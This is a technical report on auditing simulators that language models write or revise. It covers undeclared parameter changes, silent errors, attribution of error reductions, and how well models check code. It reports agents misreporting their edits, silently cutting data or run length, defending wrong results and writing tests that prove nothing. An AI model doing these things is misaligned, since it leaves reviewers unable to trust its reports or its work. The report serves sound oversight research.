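| Parameter | Baseline | Revised version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling constant k | 0.05 per minute | 0.04 per minute | Declared |
| Evaporation coefficient | None | 0.02 | Declared, but without effect |
| Time step | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | Undeclared |
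| Readings left out at the start | None | First 10 minutes | Undeclared |
| Room temperature | 20 °C | 20 °C | Unchanged |

In this example, the language model wrote a function for evaporation, but the main program never calls it. A reviewer can discover this by doubling the evaporation coefficient. If every temperature stays the same to the last digit, the coefficient had no effect on that run. It could still matter in other runs. For example, the program might apply evaporation only above 60 °C, and the test might have used lukewarm coffee. The reviewer should therefore repeat the test under the conditions where the coefficient should have the largest effect.

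The simplest way to record the parameter values is to have the program print them after it has read all its settings, just before the first time step, and again whenever one changes. This misses numbers typed directly into equations, so the reviewer also has to search the code for unnamed constants.

### What a comparison of source files misses

Programmers usually compare two versions of a program with a tool that highlights the lines that differ. This is a good way to start an audit, but the text of a file doesn't always determine the values the program uses.

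Many parameter values come from defaults. If the coffee program calls a library without specifying a time step, the library uses its default, which a library update can change without any change to the coffee program's own file. Defaults are common in generated simulators because people rarely specify everything in a request. *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (2026) points out that different ways of filling these gaps can all be physically valid yet produce scientifically different simulations.

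A later setting can also override an earlier one, as when the file contains k = 0.05 but a separate settings file replaces it with 0.04. The order of commands matters for the same reason in LAMMPS, a molecular dynamics program that simulates the movement of individual atoms. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), experts scored generated LAMMPS scripts against a checklist of parameters for each task. The paper describes this method as reliable but too slow for large numbers of scripts, and the checklists do not transfer easily to other kinds of simulation.

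When units change, an auditor can see a parameter change where there is none or miss a real one. Replacing 0.05 per minute with 3 per hour changes the text but not the physics. If the revision instead switches the program's clock from minutes to seconds and leaves the line k = 0.05 unchanged, the coffee cools 60 times too fast. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a simulator in which Claude used 12 for the molar mass of carbon where the units required 0.012, which made the resulting densities wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

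Agents sometimes revise code that never runs. A changed line can also run without affecting the results. In one version of Chiang and He's simulator, Claude attached a chemical reaction to a boundary inside the simulated object. The software ignored reactions there, so the reaction was in the input file but missing from the equations. In another version, the program calculated growth from a fixed concentration of methane gas instead of the simulated one, so changes in the simulated concentration had no effect on growth.

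### Descriptions that do not match the changes

Evidence on how often agents misreport their changes comes from ordinary software. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. Using an automatic score, it classed 1.7% of the descriptions as highly inconsistent with the code, with rates ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These rates are uncertain because the score relied on rough signs, such as whether the agent had changed the types of file it mentioned, and missed 45% of the inconsistent descriptions in a sample labelled by people.

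Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by hand. The most common fault, found in 45.4%, was claiming a change the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. A parameter audit has to check for both, and omissions are harder to notice because someone reading the description has no reason to look for them.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more reassuring result, that agents' descriptions generally agree with their edits. But it measures similarity of meaning, so a description that gives k as 0.04 when the code contains 0.4 would probably still score well, even though that difference could matter more in a simulator than the rest of the description.

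Agents have a reason to make undeclared changes when a program is too slow or needs too much memory. According to *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents that reproduce machine-learning experiments might silently use less data, fewer training steps or a lower resolution. Yu and colleagues set the permitted values in a contract before the run. If the computer runs out of memory, the contract allows the agent to process fewer images at a time, but not to shrink them from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels. A contract for the coffee simulator could allow a smaller time step but forbid a larger one or a shorter run.

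Researchers can also prevent some undeclared changes by limiting what the language model can edit. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models*, the language model cannot edit the calibration code or the constraints on the parameters. A separate program checks each set of values the model proposes, and a log stores the values with the model's written reasons and the resulting errors. If a calibration fails, a reviewer can check the log to see whether the model misread the errors or kept alternating between two regions.

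### Benign, silent and loud errors

An undeclared change may be harmless. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give the example of a user who requests a time step of 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) for a molecular dynamics simulation.

| Time step that the agent uses | Result | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
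| 1 femtosecond | The run takes longer, but the physics is still valid | Benign |
| 3 femtoseconds | The run finishes, but the thermodynamics is wrong | Silent |
| 10 femtoseconds | The simulation crashes | Loud |

The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. The 3-femtosecond step is closer to the requested value than the 10-femtosecond step, but it is more dangerous because the output shows no sign of a problem.

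Paimon uses several agents to calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. In an early stage, it gives hydrogen atoms the mass of tritium, a form of hydrogen about three times as heavy, to speed up the preparation of the liquid. It must restore the normal mass before the next stage, since heavier atoms move differently. A reviewer who checks the mass only once could miss a failure to restore it, and so needs the values from every stage.

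Park and colleagues ran the complete workflow 30 times. Twenty-two runs had no errors, four had benign errors and four had silent errors. In four of the eight faulty runs, the simulation was slightly too short for a reliable estimate, and the agent reported the result instead of extending it as its instructions required. The agent warned the user in three of these runs, and Park and colleagues called those errors benign. It gave no warning in the fourth, so that error was silent. A single agent with the same instructions and tools produced 12 silent errors and one loud error in 30 runs. Both sets of runs cover only one type of calculation.

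Errors in the evaluation can be just as hard to see. In a separate test of 100 scripts from an early version of the LAMMPS agent, one passed. The other 99 used an analysis option that corrected for the drift of the selected atoms instead of the drift of the whole system. Even if the simulated motion was correct, the reported measurement would have been wrong. Adding a language model that marked the relevant passages in the LAMMPS manual raised the pass rate to 66%.

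### The false summit and silent drift study

Chiang and He followed an electrical engineer with no training in fluid mechanics who used language models to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the real process, methane flows through a hot tube at low pressure and leaves carbon on copper foil. The engineer built the simulation in MOOSE with GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6.

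When the researcher asked for the whole simulator in one prompt, no attempt converged. The researcher then worked in six stages, starting with the temperature alone and adding gas flow and chemistry later. The simulation had to pass a numerical test at each stage. Each assistant went through the stages twice, once without guidance from the literature and once with four explicit instructions based on it.

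In the third stage without this guidance, GPT set the speed of the gas entering the tube to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45. The test for this stage required the speed along the centre of the tube to be twice the inlet speed, a ratio that holds for any inlet speed. The next two stages tested how much the gas sped up as it was heated and whether mass was conserved, so those tests would not have caught the error either. The researcher found it in the sixth stage, 13 prompts after GPT introduced it. Chiang and He call this kind of failure silent drift.

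A hand calculation would have exposed the mistake immediately. If Q is the gas flow measured at standard pressure p₀ and temperature T₀, and A is the cross-section of the tube, the inlet speed is

v = Q × (p₀/p) × (T/T₀) / A

The flow was 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute at standard conditions. At the tube's much lower pressure and an inlet temperature of 300 K, the gas takes up about 1,040 times as much space, or 1,750 cubic centimetres per second. Dividing this by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives 345 centimetres (3.45 metres) per second. The wrong value is 4.2 times as high, and the furnace temperature of 1,273 K is also 4.2 times the inlet temperature. GPT may have calculated the inlet speed as if the gas were already at furnace temperature.

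The study's other type of failure is the false summit, a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. Without the instructions from the literature, both assistants ignored the change in gas density when they wrote the equation for methane transport. The simulated methane concentration then fell in the heated part of the tube, as if the copper were consuming it, and in one version it reached 27% of its inlet value. Switching off the chemical reaction reveals the fault, because the concentration should then be the same at both ends of the tube.

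A second false summit occurred even with the instructions. Claude first left out the factor that slows graphene growth as the copper fills up. A later version included this factor but inverted a formula for gas density, and graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second. Chiang and He estimate this was about 200 times too fast. Their formula for the expected time gives roughly 880 seconds with the constants from the final GPT simulators, so the discrepancy may have been larger. The simulation still converged and conserved mass. When the researcher questioned the result in three prompts, Claude defended it each time with a plausible argument about reaction rates. A manual check of the equations found the faults.

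The four instructions reduced the number of prompts in the final stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude, but they did not eliminate errors in units and formulas or the confident defence of wrong results. The study shows that these failures can happen but not how common they are, because it covers one researcher and one application, and the researcher classified the failures without an independent check. Practice may also explain some of the reduction in prompts, since the same person worked through all the conditions. The GPT version also changed partway through.

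### What unchanged parameters establish

If the audit shows that the starting temperature, time step and error measure stayed the same, the reviewer can rule them out as causes of an error reduction. The audit can also show that a revision preserved measured constants. For example, if someone measured a room temperature of 20 °C, the language model should not change it to 23 °C just to make the simulated curve fit better.

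An unchanged value can still be wrong. A comparison of successive versions of the graphene simulator would have listed the incorrect inlet speed as unchanged for 13 prompts. Similarly, Vid2Sid's underwater test used the same fixed body parameters for the robot tentacle with every method, which treated the methods equally but did not show that the parameters were correct.

To catch such errors, the audit needs another column for the source of each value, such as a measurement, a calculation, a publication, a default or a fit. Chiang and He recommend archiving such a table with the input files. It would also have helped with the growth-rate constant in their study. GPT's first value was about 53 times too small, so almost no graphene formed. The replacement gave a plausible rate, but nobody had calibrated it against measured growth, so a reader who saw only the number could easily mistake it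 for an experimental result.

A revision can also leave a parameter at a value that was correct for the old program but is wrong for the new one. If researchers fitted k = 0.05 with a program that ignored evaporation, k already accounts for some of the heat that evaporation removed. Adding an evaporation term while keeping k at 0.05 counts this heat loss twice, so an unchanged k is a reason to recalibrate.

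### Which change reduced the error?

Suppose a revision of the coffee simulator contains a declared change A, which adds evaporation, and an undeclared change B, which reduces the time step. A reviewer runs the simulator on the same trajectories with neither change, with A alone, with B alone, and with both.

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 |
| A only | 8 |
| B only | 9 |
| A and B | 4 |

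The error falls by 6 in total. Reverting A in the revised version raises the error from 4 to 9, and reverting B raises it from 4 to 8, which suggests that A contributed 5 and B contributed 4. These add up to 9, more than the total fall. Adding each change alone to the baseline gives 2 for A and 1 for B, which add up to only 3. The remaining 3 appears only when both changes are present, so reverting them one at a time counts it twice and adding them one at a time leaves it out.

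Shapley averaging, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging over every order in which the changes could be made.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 2 | 4 |
| B, then A | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The averages add up to 6. For n changes, the credit to change i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other changes, |S| is the number of changes in S, and v(S) is the fall in error when the program includes only those changes. This requires 2ⁿ versions of the program, or 1,024 for ten changes. A reviewer can reduce the work by sampling random orders, or by treating all the declared changes as A and all the undeclared ones as B. Changes that make no sense separately, such as an evaporation term and its coefficient, should stay together.

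Shapley averaging splits the joint effect equally by convention, so 3.5 is not the error reduction A would achieve by itself. For a claim about evaporation, the reviewer should use the same time step in both versions. Evaporation reduces the error by 20% with the old step (from 10 to 8) and by 56% with the new one (from 9 to 4). The 56% is the better figure because the smaller step solves the equations more accurately. It is slightly below the 60% that the authors would have credited to A alone. If B had made the time step larger, the error of 4 might be low because two mistakes cancel out, and the reviewer should reduce the step to check.

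If a reviewer removes evaporation and re-runs the code with a value of k fitted with evaporation included, the simpler version will look worse than it would with k refitted. Such a re-run still measures the edit's effect on that particular program, but comparing how well the two structures can fit requires recalibrating each version.

### Keeping a record during the revision

An audit after the fact is easier if the revision loop records its changes. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, automatically divide each program into functions and named constants. After every revision they store

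C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]} and Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p)

where p[n] is the code of component n in the old program, p′[n] is its code in the new one, and μ is the list of all the scores. If a coffee revision changes the cooling function and the time step, C contains both names and Δ contains the change in every error measure.

The records also compare each revision with the first program in the search. A revision that raises the error from 4 to 5 may still belong to a promising line of programs if the first program had an error of 10. The language model receives these records when it writes later versions.

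Lin and colleagues tested the method on programs that rank search results. The average score on held-out questions was 0.346 with the records and 0.323 for the same search without them. In a smaller test on three of the twelve datasets, about half of the improvement came from giving the model several scores instead of one, and the rest from linking the scores to the changed components. The records made no difference on a geometry problem with only one score.

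This study did not test simulators, and its records are less complete than an audit. They compare only source code, so they would miss a changed library default. They also link the change in score to all the edits together, so measuring each edit's effect would still require re-runs.

### Separating structure from calibration

SOCIA-EVO, by Hua and colleagues, leaves the parameters to a numerical search, as G-Sim does. The search runs as an inner loop before each new structure is scored, so that structures can be compared at their best parameter values. This is meant to keep the language model from rewriting a correct rule when only a number is wrong.

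The system first writes a specification, which human experts review. The specification lists the parameters that the search may adjust and their permitted ranges, so an auditor can start from that list. In a simulator of people's daily movements, for example, the search can shift the start of the day by up to 120 minutes in either direction.

Hua and colleagues tested the inner loop by removing it and having the language model choose the parameters itself. In a simulation of mask-wearing among 100 residents, the error rose from 0.07 to about 0.54, a larger increase than removing any other part of the system caused. The language model was evidently much worse than the numerical search at choosing parameter values. This test doesn't show how much the structural revisions contributed.

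The separation also leaves out the evaluation code, which the language model can revise too. In the movement task, the first version's evaluation code failed to match many places and coordinates. Repairing it made some errors look larger because the failed matches had hidden real differences. A later version changed how the distance measure handled missing coordinates. When the researchers calibrated the simulator on normal days and tested it on the pandemic, the distance error fell 92%, from 6.57 in the first version to 0.53 in the fifth. Some of this reduction may come from the changes in evaluation. Scoring all five versions with the final evaluation code would separate the effect of those changes from improvements in the simulator.

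### Parameters that compensate for one another

Calibration can return the wrong parameter values even when the simulator's structure is correct. Suppose coffee at 90 °C cools in a 20 °C room with a cooling constant of k = 0.05 per minute. A simulator with a room temperature of 40 °C and k = 0.074 stays within 0.25 °C of the correct curve for the first five minutes, because the higher k makes up for the smaller temperature difference. After an hour, it predicts 40.6 °C instead of 23.5 °C.

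To find out whether the data determine the room temperature, a reviewer can fix it at 20, 30 and 40 °C in turn and refit k each time. If all three fits are about equally good, the recording is too short to determine the temperature. A longer recording would help, but measuring the room temperature directly is easier.

Sometimes no amount of data of the same kind can determine every parameter. For a cup of coffee, Newton's cooling constant k is how easily heat leaves the cup divided by how much heat the coffee stores per degree. Doubling both leaves k and the predicted temperatures unchanged, so a perfect fit would support the value of k but not the two values used to calculate it.

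Similarly, the two final GPT simulators in the graphene study had growth constants that differed by a factor of six, but they predicted the same initial growth rate because a difference in how they treated hydrogen offset this. Both conserved mass almost perfectly. They would probably disagree at another hydrogen pressure, so growth measurements at several pressures could help determine which is better.

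A simulator of mask-wearing from SOCIA-EVO shows what can happen when two parameters do the same job. In this version, written by the open model Qwen3-Next-80B, the share of a person's relatives who wore masks had two coefficients, w and β. Their combined effect was

w × share + β × share = (w + β) × share

The data can determine only the sum of w and β, so w = 0.3 and β = 0.1 fit exactly as well as w = 0.1 and β = 0.3. The simulator treated co-workers and neighbours the same way. Calibration set all these coefficients to zero, so the simulated residents ignored everyone around them.

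The language model attributed the zero values to the duplicate coefficients and the calibration's penalty on large values, and proposed removing w and keeping β. The duplication explains why the data could not separate w from β, but not why both became zero. The penalty may have contributed, or the simulator's other terms may have fitted the data well enough without social influence. Whatever the cause, the run-time values showed that social influence had no effect in the simulator, which a comparison of source files would have missed because the code still included it.

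### Whether knowing the changes helps a model respond

A parameter audit shows what changed, but a language model may not be able to use that information to make a repair. *PACE-Bench* (Zhan, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tests how well models adapt a design when the physics around it changes. In one example, a vehicle works on rough ground but fails on ice. The model has 20 attempts to revise the program that builds and controls the design, and receives simulator measurements after each one.

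Normally, the model receives only a list of parameters that might have changed. In one experiment, Zhan and colleagues also told the model which ones had changed and their exact new values. They tested three methods with each of three small Qwen3 models.

| Model | Success with changes hidden | Success with changes revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.6–9.4% | 10.0–12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5–17.9% | 8.8–13.3% |
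| Qwen3-14B | 7.3–17.1% | 9.8–14.6% |

The smallest model improved with all three methods, but most results for the larger models stayed the same or got worse. The best result was 14.6% with the changes revealed and 17.9% with them hidden. Zhan and colleagues conclude that redesigning the mechanism is harder for these models than working out what changed.

The two best results differ by only 3.3 percentage points, which is fewer than two of the about 48 pairs of environments in the experiment. The models also had to adapt a design to new physics, whereas someone repairing a simulator has to correct the physics itself. An exact list of changed parameters could be more useful for that task, since reverting an unwanted change may be enough to fix the simulator.

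## How well language models check simulation code

Reading every equation and parameter in a large simulator can take a reviewer days. A second language model could do much of that work, but it could also pass a faulty simulator or reject a correct one. Rejecting a correct simulator can also lead to errors, because someone who then tries to repair a correct cooling law will introduce a fault.

### Comparing four views of one system

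*Solver to System* (Berman, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake with a dataset called Solver2System, which contains 32 short Python programs that solve textbook equations for heat, waves and moving fluids. Each program has a corrupted copy that still runs but gets the physics wrong, for example because of a reversed sign or an extra term.

In one experiment, eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received four views of the same system: the code, the equation, a description in words and a trajectory. Either all four agreed or exactly one was wrong. The task was to detect any disagreement and identify the view that caused it.

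| Faulty view | Cases in which the models reported a disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Code | 63% |
| Trajectory with its time steps shuffled | 75% |
| Trajectory from the corrupted program | 88% |

The models reported a disagreement in nearly half of the cases that had none. At these rates, a model checking 100 simulators, ten of them with corrupted code, would flag about six of the ten corrupted ones and about 42 of the 90 correct ones, so only 13% of its flags would be right. Newer Qwen models were better at identifying the faulty view once they had detected a disagreement, but their false-alarm rate did not fall.

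When the code was corrupted, the models blamed the correct trajectory in 21% of cases. This mistake could lead someone reviewing an error reduction to discard good thermometer readings and keep a bad simulator.

The models were also 6.4 percentage points less likely to identify a wrong equation when the code used meaningless variable names, even though the equation was the same. MooseBench's fixed comparison of equations ignores variable names, so it doesn't have this weakness.

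### What running the code adds

Berman and colleagues tested two of Google's models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on a different task, so their results are not comparable with those of the open-weight models. Each model first received only the code and had to decide whether it was physically valid. The model could then take up to six actions to edit and run the simulator or analyse its output, and could change its verdict afterwards. Some programs had misleading comments or meaningless variable names.

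Running the code helped most when the first verdicts were poor. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 without step-by-step reasoning by 9.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 at its high reasoning setting was already right 93% of the time without running the code, and gained only 1.9 points. It used an average of 2.4 actions, compared with 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 with reasoning, and tended to run small, targeted tests rather than repeatedly change the simulator.

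After running the code, both models rejected at least 120 of the 128 corrupted programs at every reasoning setting. They differed much more on the correct programs. When the comments were misleading, Gemini 2.5 without reasoning accepted only 25% of them. A test with only corrupted programs would have missed this weakness.

Some of the correct verdicts rested on a wrong diagnosis. When Gemini 2.5 used reasoning and correctly rejected a program, its explanation missed every real fault in 31% of cases and made a false claim about the code in 21%. In one program that simulated a moving fluid, a reversed sign made the computed values grow without limit. Gemini 2.5 without reasoning detected the failure but attributed it to the calculation of the shock speed, which was correct.

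Gemini 3.7 always named at least one corrupted line when it correctly rejected a program, and at the high setting it made false claims in 3.2% of cases. Another Gemini model graded these explanations, and a human expert agreed with it about which faults the explanations identified in 18 of 20 cases.

Even Gemini 3.7 accepted some invalid programs. In a wave simulation, it missed an extra force that violated conservation laws. It labelled the program valid after saved values from the simulation matched the expected values. This test could not expose the extra force because the behaviour it checked already included that force.

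These programs are short and solve well-known equations that probably appear many times in the models' training data. A simulator that has thousands of lines and solves an unusual equation could be much harder to check.

### Whether a flaw changes the decision

Every simulator leaves something out, so a review needs to judge whether a flaw affects the conclusion as well as find it. A coffee simulator without evaporation predicts the wrong temperatures, but it may still correctly rank two open mugs with different walls. If one mug has a lid, the same omission could reverse the ranking.

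In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell such cases apart. They took a simulator of the computer systems that run language models and altered one calculation at a time. The tested model had to choose the fastest of four designs. It could read the altered simulator's code, settings and predictions, but could not run anything and was not told what had changed.

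The 58 problems form 29 pairs. Both problems in a pair have the same four designs, the same flaw and the same recommendation from the altered simulator, but different workloads. The original simulator also ranks the recommended design first in the "upheld" problem, but ranks a different one first in the "overturned" problem.

In one pair, a job may start on one processor and finish on another, which requires a data transfer. All transfers leaving a processor should share one network connection. The altered simulator gave each route its own connection, which made the recommended design look faster than it was. The best alternative involved no transfers, so the flaw did not affect it.

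| Workload | Recommended design, altered simulator | Recommended design, original simulator | Design without transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 2.83 s | 3.03 s | 3.47 s |
| Overturned | 1.65 s | 2.06 s | 1.82 s |

The times are 95th percentiles, so 95% of requests finish within the time given. The flaw hides 0.2 seconds of delay in the upheld problem and 0.4 seconds in the overturned one, and only the larger delay changes the winner. A model has to estimate how much delay the flaw hides to answer both problems reliably.

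For the upheld workload, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol estimated a corrected time of about 3.03 seconds and kept the recommended design. Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated 2.02 seconds for the overturned workload and correctly switched designs. It noticed the same flaw in the upheld workload, but it mentioned severe congestion without estimating the delay and abandoned the best design.

### Judgment and disposition

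If U is the percentage of upheld problems a model solves and O the percentage of overturned ones, Hwang and colleagues define

judgment: J = (U + O) / 2

disposition: D = (U − O) / 2

A model that always follows the simulator solves all of the upheld problems and none of the overturned ones, so J = 50 and D = +50. A negative D means the model does better when the recommendation is wrong. Both numbers are needed because two models with the same J can make opposite kinds of mistakes.

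The thirteen models attempted every problem three times. These are some of the results after each model had reviewed its first choice.

| Model | U | O | J | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 | −3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 | −7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 | +10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94 | 37 | 66 | +29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 | +24 |
| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 | +49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 | +49 |

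GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol scored far above the other models, several of which did hardly better than a rule that always trusts the simulator. Twelve of the thirteen models scored at least 97 when they received the original simulator instead of the altered one, so they could read the evidence well enough.

The models named the flaw in 1,238 of their 2,262 responses but still chose the wrong design in 319 of those (26%). GPT-6 Astra named the flaw every time but got eight of its 174 answers wrong, seven of them by abandoning a valid recommendation.

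Telling a model to look for faults can simply bias it toward finding them. Hwang and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code against the system specification before answering. With this instruction, the model named the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112. It solved 59 of the 87 overturned problems, up from 34, but the number of upheld problems it solved fell from 76 to 60. The instruction may have hinted that something was wrong.

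The models did better when the prompt asked a more specific question. In two smaller experiments, it asked whether the flaw affected all the designs equally and whether any evidence overturned the existing ranking. The models solved both problems in 37 of 60 pairs in each experiment, compared with 31 and 30 under the standard review.

Showing a model the simulator's predictions may also bias its review. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 89 when it saw only the code and settings, and 79 when it also saw the predictions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scores were 59 and 55. A reviewer could therefore ask the model to assess the code before showing it the claimed error reduction.

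SIRIS covers one kind of computer system, and its correct answers come from another simulator, so a high score does not show that a model could choose the best design on real hardware. A reviewer who can run code also has an easier option that SIRIS did not allow, which is to correct the flaw, rerun every version and see whether the conclusion changes.

### When the test and the code disagree

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, published by OpenAI in July 2026) describes eight projects in which agents rewrote or improved scientific software. Most of the projects concern genomics or statistics, not simulations of physical systems. The developers wrote the accounts themselves, so the cases illustrate what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

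One team used agents to build HelixForge, a program that inserts known mutations into real DNA data. A test of the balance between the two DNA strands raised a false alarm because of how it sampled the data, and the agents responded by changing the program, which was correct. Similarly, an agent revising a coffee simulator might change a correct cooling law because the evaluation script confused Celsius with Fahrenheit.

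Another team had Claude Code rewrite STAR, a program that matches fragments of RNA to a genome. The agent repeatedly based decisions about short fragments on code in STAR that runs only for long ones. The team let the agent edit STAR so that it could follow individual fragments through both programs. Editing the long-fragment code did not change the output, which showed that the mismatch between the programs had another cause.

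The STAR project stalled at about 90% agreement because several bugs overlapped. Fixing one made the test results worse, so the agent undid the fix. Agreement rose above 99.8% after the developers let results worsen temporarily and traced each difference to its source. A revision loop that keeps only changes that improve the results can get stuck in the same way when two faults in a simulator cancel each other out.

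In a third project, agents combined 15 quality-control tools for RNA data into one program. They usually identified small numerical differences from the original tools, but labeled them "acceptable" or "scientifically valid" and moved on. The lead developer, Philip Ewels, never let the agents decide whether their own output was correct, and compared it automatically with the original tools' results.

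Agents can also write bad tests. While developing a data-compression library, one agent wrote plausible tests that passed but did not show that the method was correct. The developer found the mistakes by reading the code. When the same model writes a program and its tests, both may contain the same misreading of the task.

A fixed test with a limited scope can miss a fault too. GPT-5.2 translated a package of statistical models and added a new sampler for their parameters. The average parameter values agreed with those from the existing method, but simulation-based calibration exposed a bias in another parameter, caused by a fault in the new sampler. Simulation-based calibration had caught few of the faults in the study by Xu and colleagues, where most of the programs had wrong assumptions, but it is much better suited to finding faults in a sampling algorithm.

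The project that needed the least human help used OpenAI's models to make HI.SIM, which simulates the output of a DNA sequencer, 31% faster. Its test was unusually simple. The agent built its own test cases and accepted a change only if every byte of the output stayed the same. That test works for changes that only affect speed, but not for revisions meant to reduce error.

### Whether a second opinion helps

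A review by a different model can catch mistakes that the first one missed. Claude Code and Codex took turns writing and reviewing code when they moved MHCflurry, a program that predicts immune responses, to a new software library. The developers found that the two agents caught different errors. But some reviews led to unnecessary additions with new bugs, and people still had to question the results before the predictions matched those of the original version.

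The verdict may depend on which model gives it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 re-grade 30 of the AI-written papers that GPT-6 Astra had checked for integrity, using the same instructions and criteria. Opus passed 12 papers and Astra passed 6. They agreed on 22 papers, and Opus passed seven of the eight on which they disagreed. The software around the two models also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

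When either judge graded the same paper again, it gave the same answer on at least 93% of the criteria, so asking one judge several times would have missed most of the disagreement between the two. But both judges ranked the groups of AI developers in the same order, so one judge's comparison of the groups may be more reliable than its pass rates.

A model can also make different choices on the same problem. In SIRIS, GPT-5.6 Terra found the same flaw in two attempts at one problem but kept the correct design in only one of them. When the models reviewed their first choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 mistakes and made 10 new ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15.

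A language model and a fixed program can complement each other. In the comparison by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the claim-to-evidence checker and a language model both accepted 52 numbers, of which 51 were traceable. When the checker could not certify a number but the model accepted it, the model was correct about 80% of the time, which is too unreliable to replace a person's check.

Even an accurate review doesn't help if the agent doesn't fix the problems it raises. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and six days to answer them. The agents' own AI reviews raised many of the problems that human experts later found, and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research, and the experts rejected both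 of the agents' papers. Similarly, if a simulator is missing an evaporation term, adding "evaporation may matter" to the report doesn't fix the simulator.

### Which checks to automate

The best argument for using language models as checkers is the amount of code to check. The MHCflurry project changed nearly 10,000 lines in about 130 files, more than most reviewers could read carefully. Models can also write tests for a specific suspicion, as Gemini 3.7 did. They are improving quickly, with the judgment score in SIRIS rising from 63 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 86 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so false-alarm rates from older models may be a poor guide to those of the best current ones.

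But a model with a better average score can still share blind spots with the model that wrote the simulator. If both misread the request in the same way, the checker will accept the wrong equation. A fixed program can have blind spots too, but it gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can find out exactly what it tests. A fixed program should therefore do the parts of a review that have a definite answer.

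| Check | Work for a fixed program | Decision that needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running | Run both versions and compare their errors with the report | What tolerance to allow, and whether a mismatch comes from the code or the test |
| Equations | Compare named terms, measure the order of accuracy and add up conserved quantities | Which physics the intended use requires |
| Trajectories | Calculate the errors, the reduction and its interval | Which measure and which conditions matter |
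| Held-out data | Block access to the files and score the frozen code once | Which new conditions would test the claim |
| Parameter audit | List every changed value | Whether an undeclared change is harmless |
| Reported numbers | Match each number to a labelled result | Whether a number without a clear match has a valid source |

A language model can help with the decisions in the right-hand column by pointing out suspicious lines, suggesting explanations and proposing tests. A person should make the final decision when a mistake would be serious. Whenever possible, the reviewer should check a problem the model flags with a test that gives a definite result. If a model flags a coffee simulator's time step as possibly too large, for example, the reviewer can halve the step and see how much the temperatures change.

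Models can also write the fixed programs, but those programs need their own tests. For example, the evaluation script can be run on an invented trajectory whose error is known.

Before relying on a language model to check a simulator, a reviewer can measure the model's error rates on that simulator. For example, the reviewer can make ten copies of the code with known faults and ten without, then submit all twenty in random order. If the model finds nine of the faults but also rejects five of the clean copies, the reviewer can use its alarms to decide where to look first, but they are not a good enough reason to change the code. The faults should include realistic ones, such as a missing evaporation term or a wrong unit, because a checker that detects only crashes and impossible temperatures would miss the silent failures that matter most.
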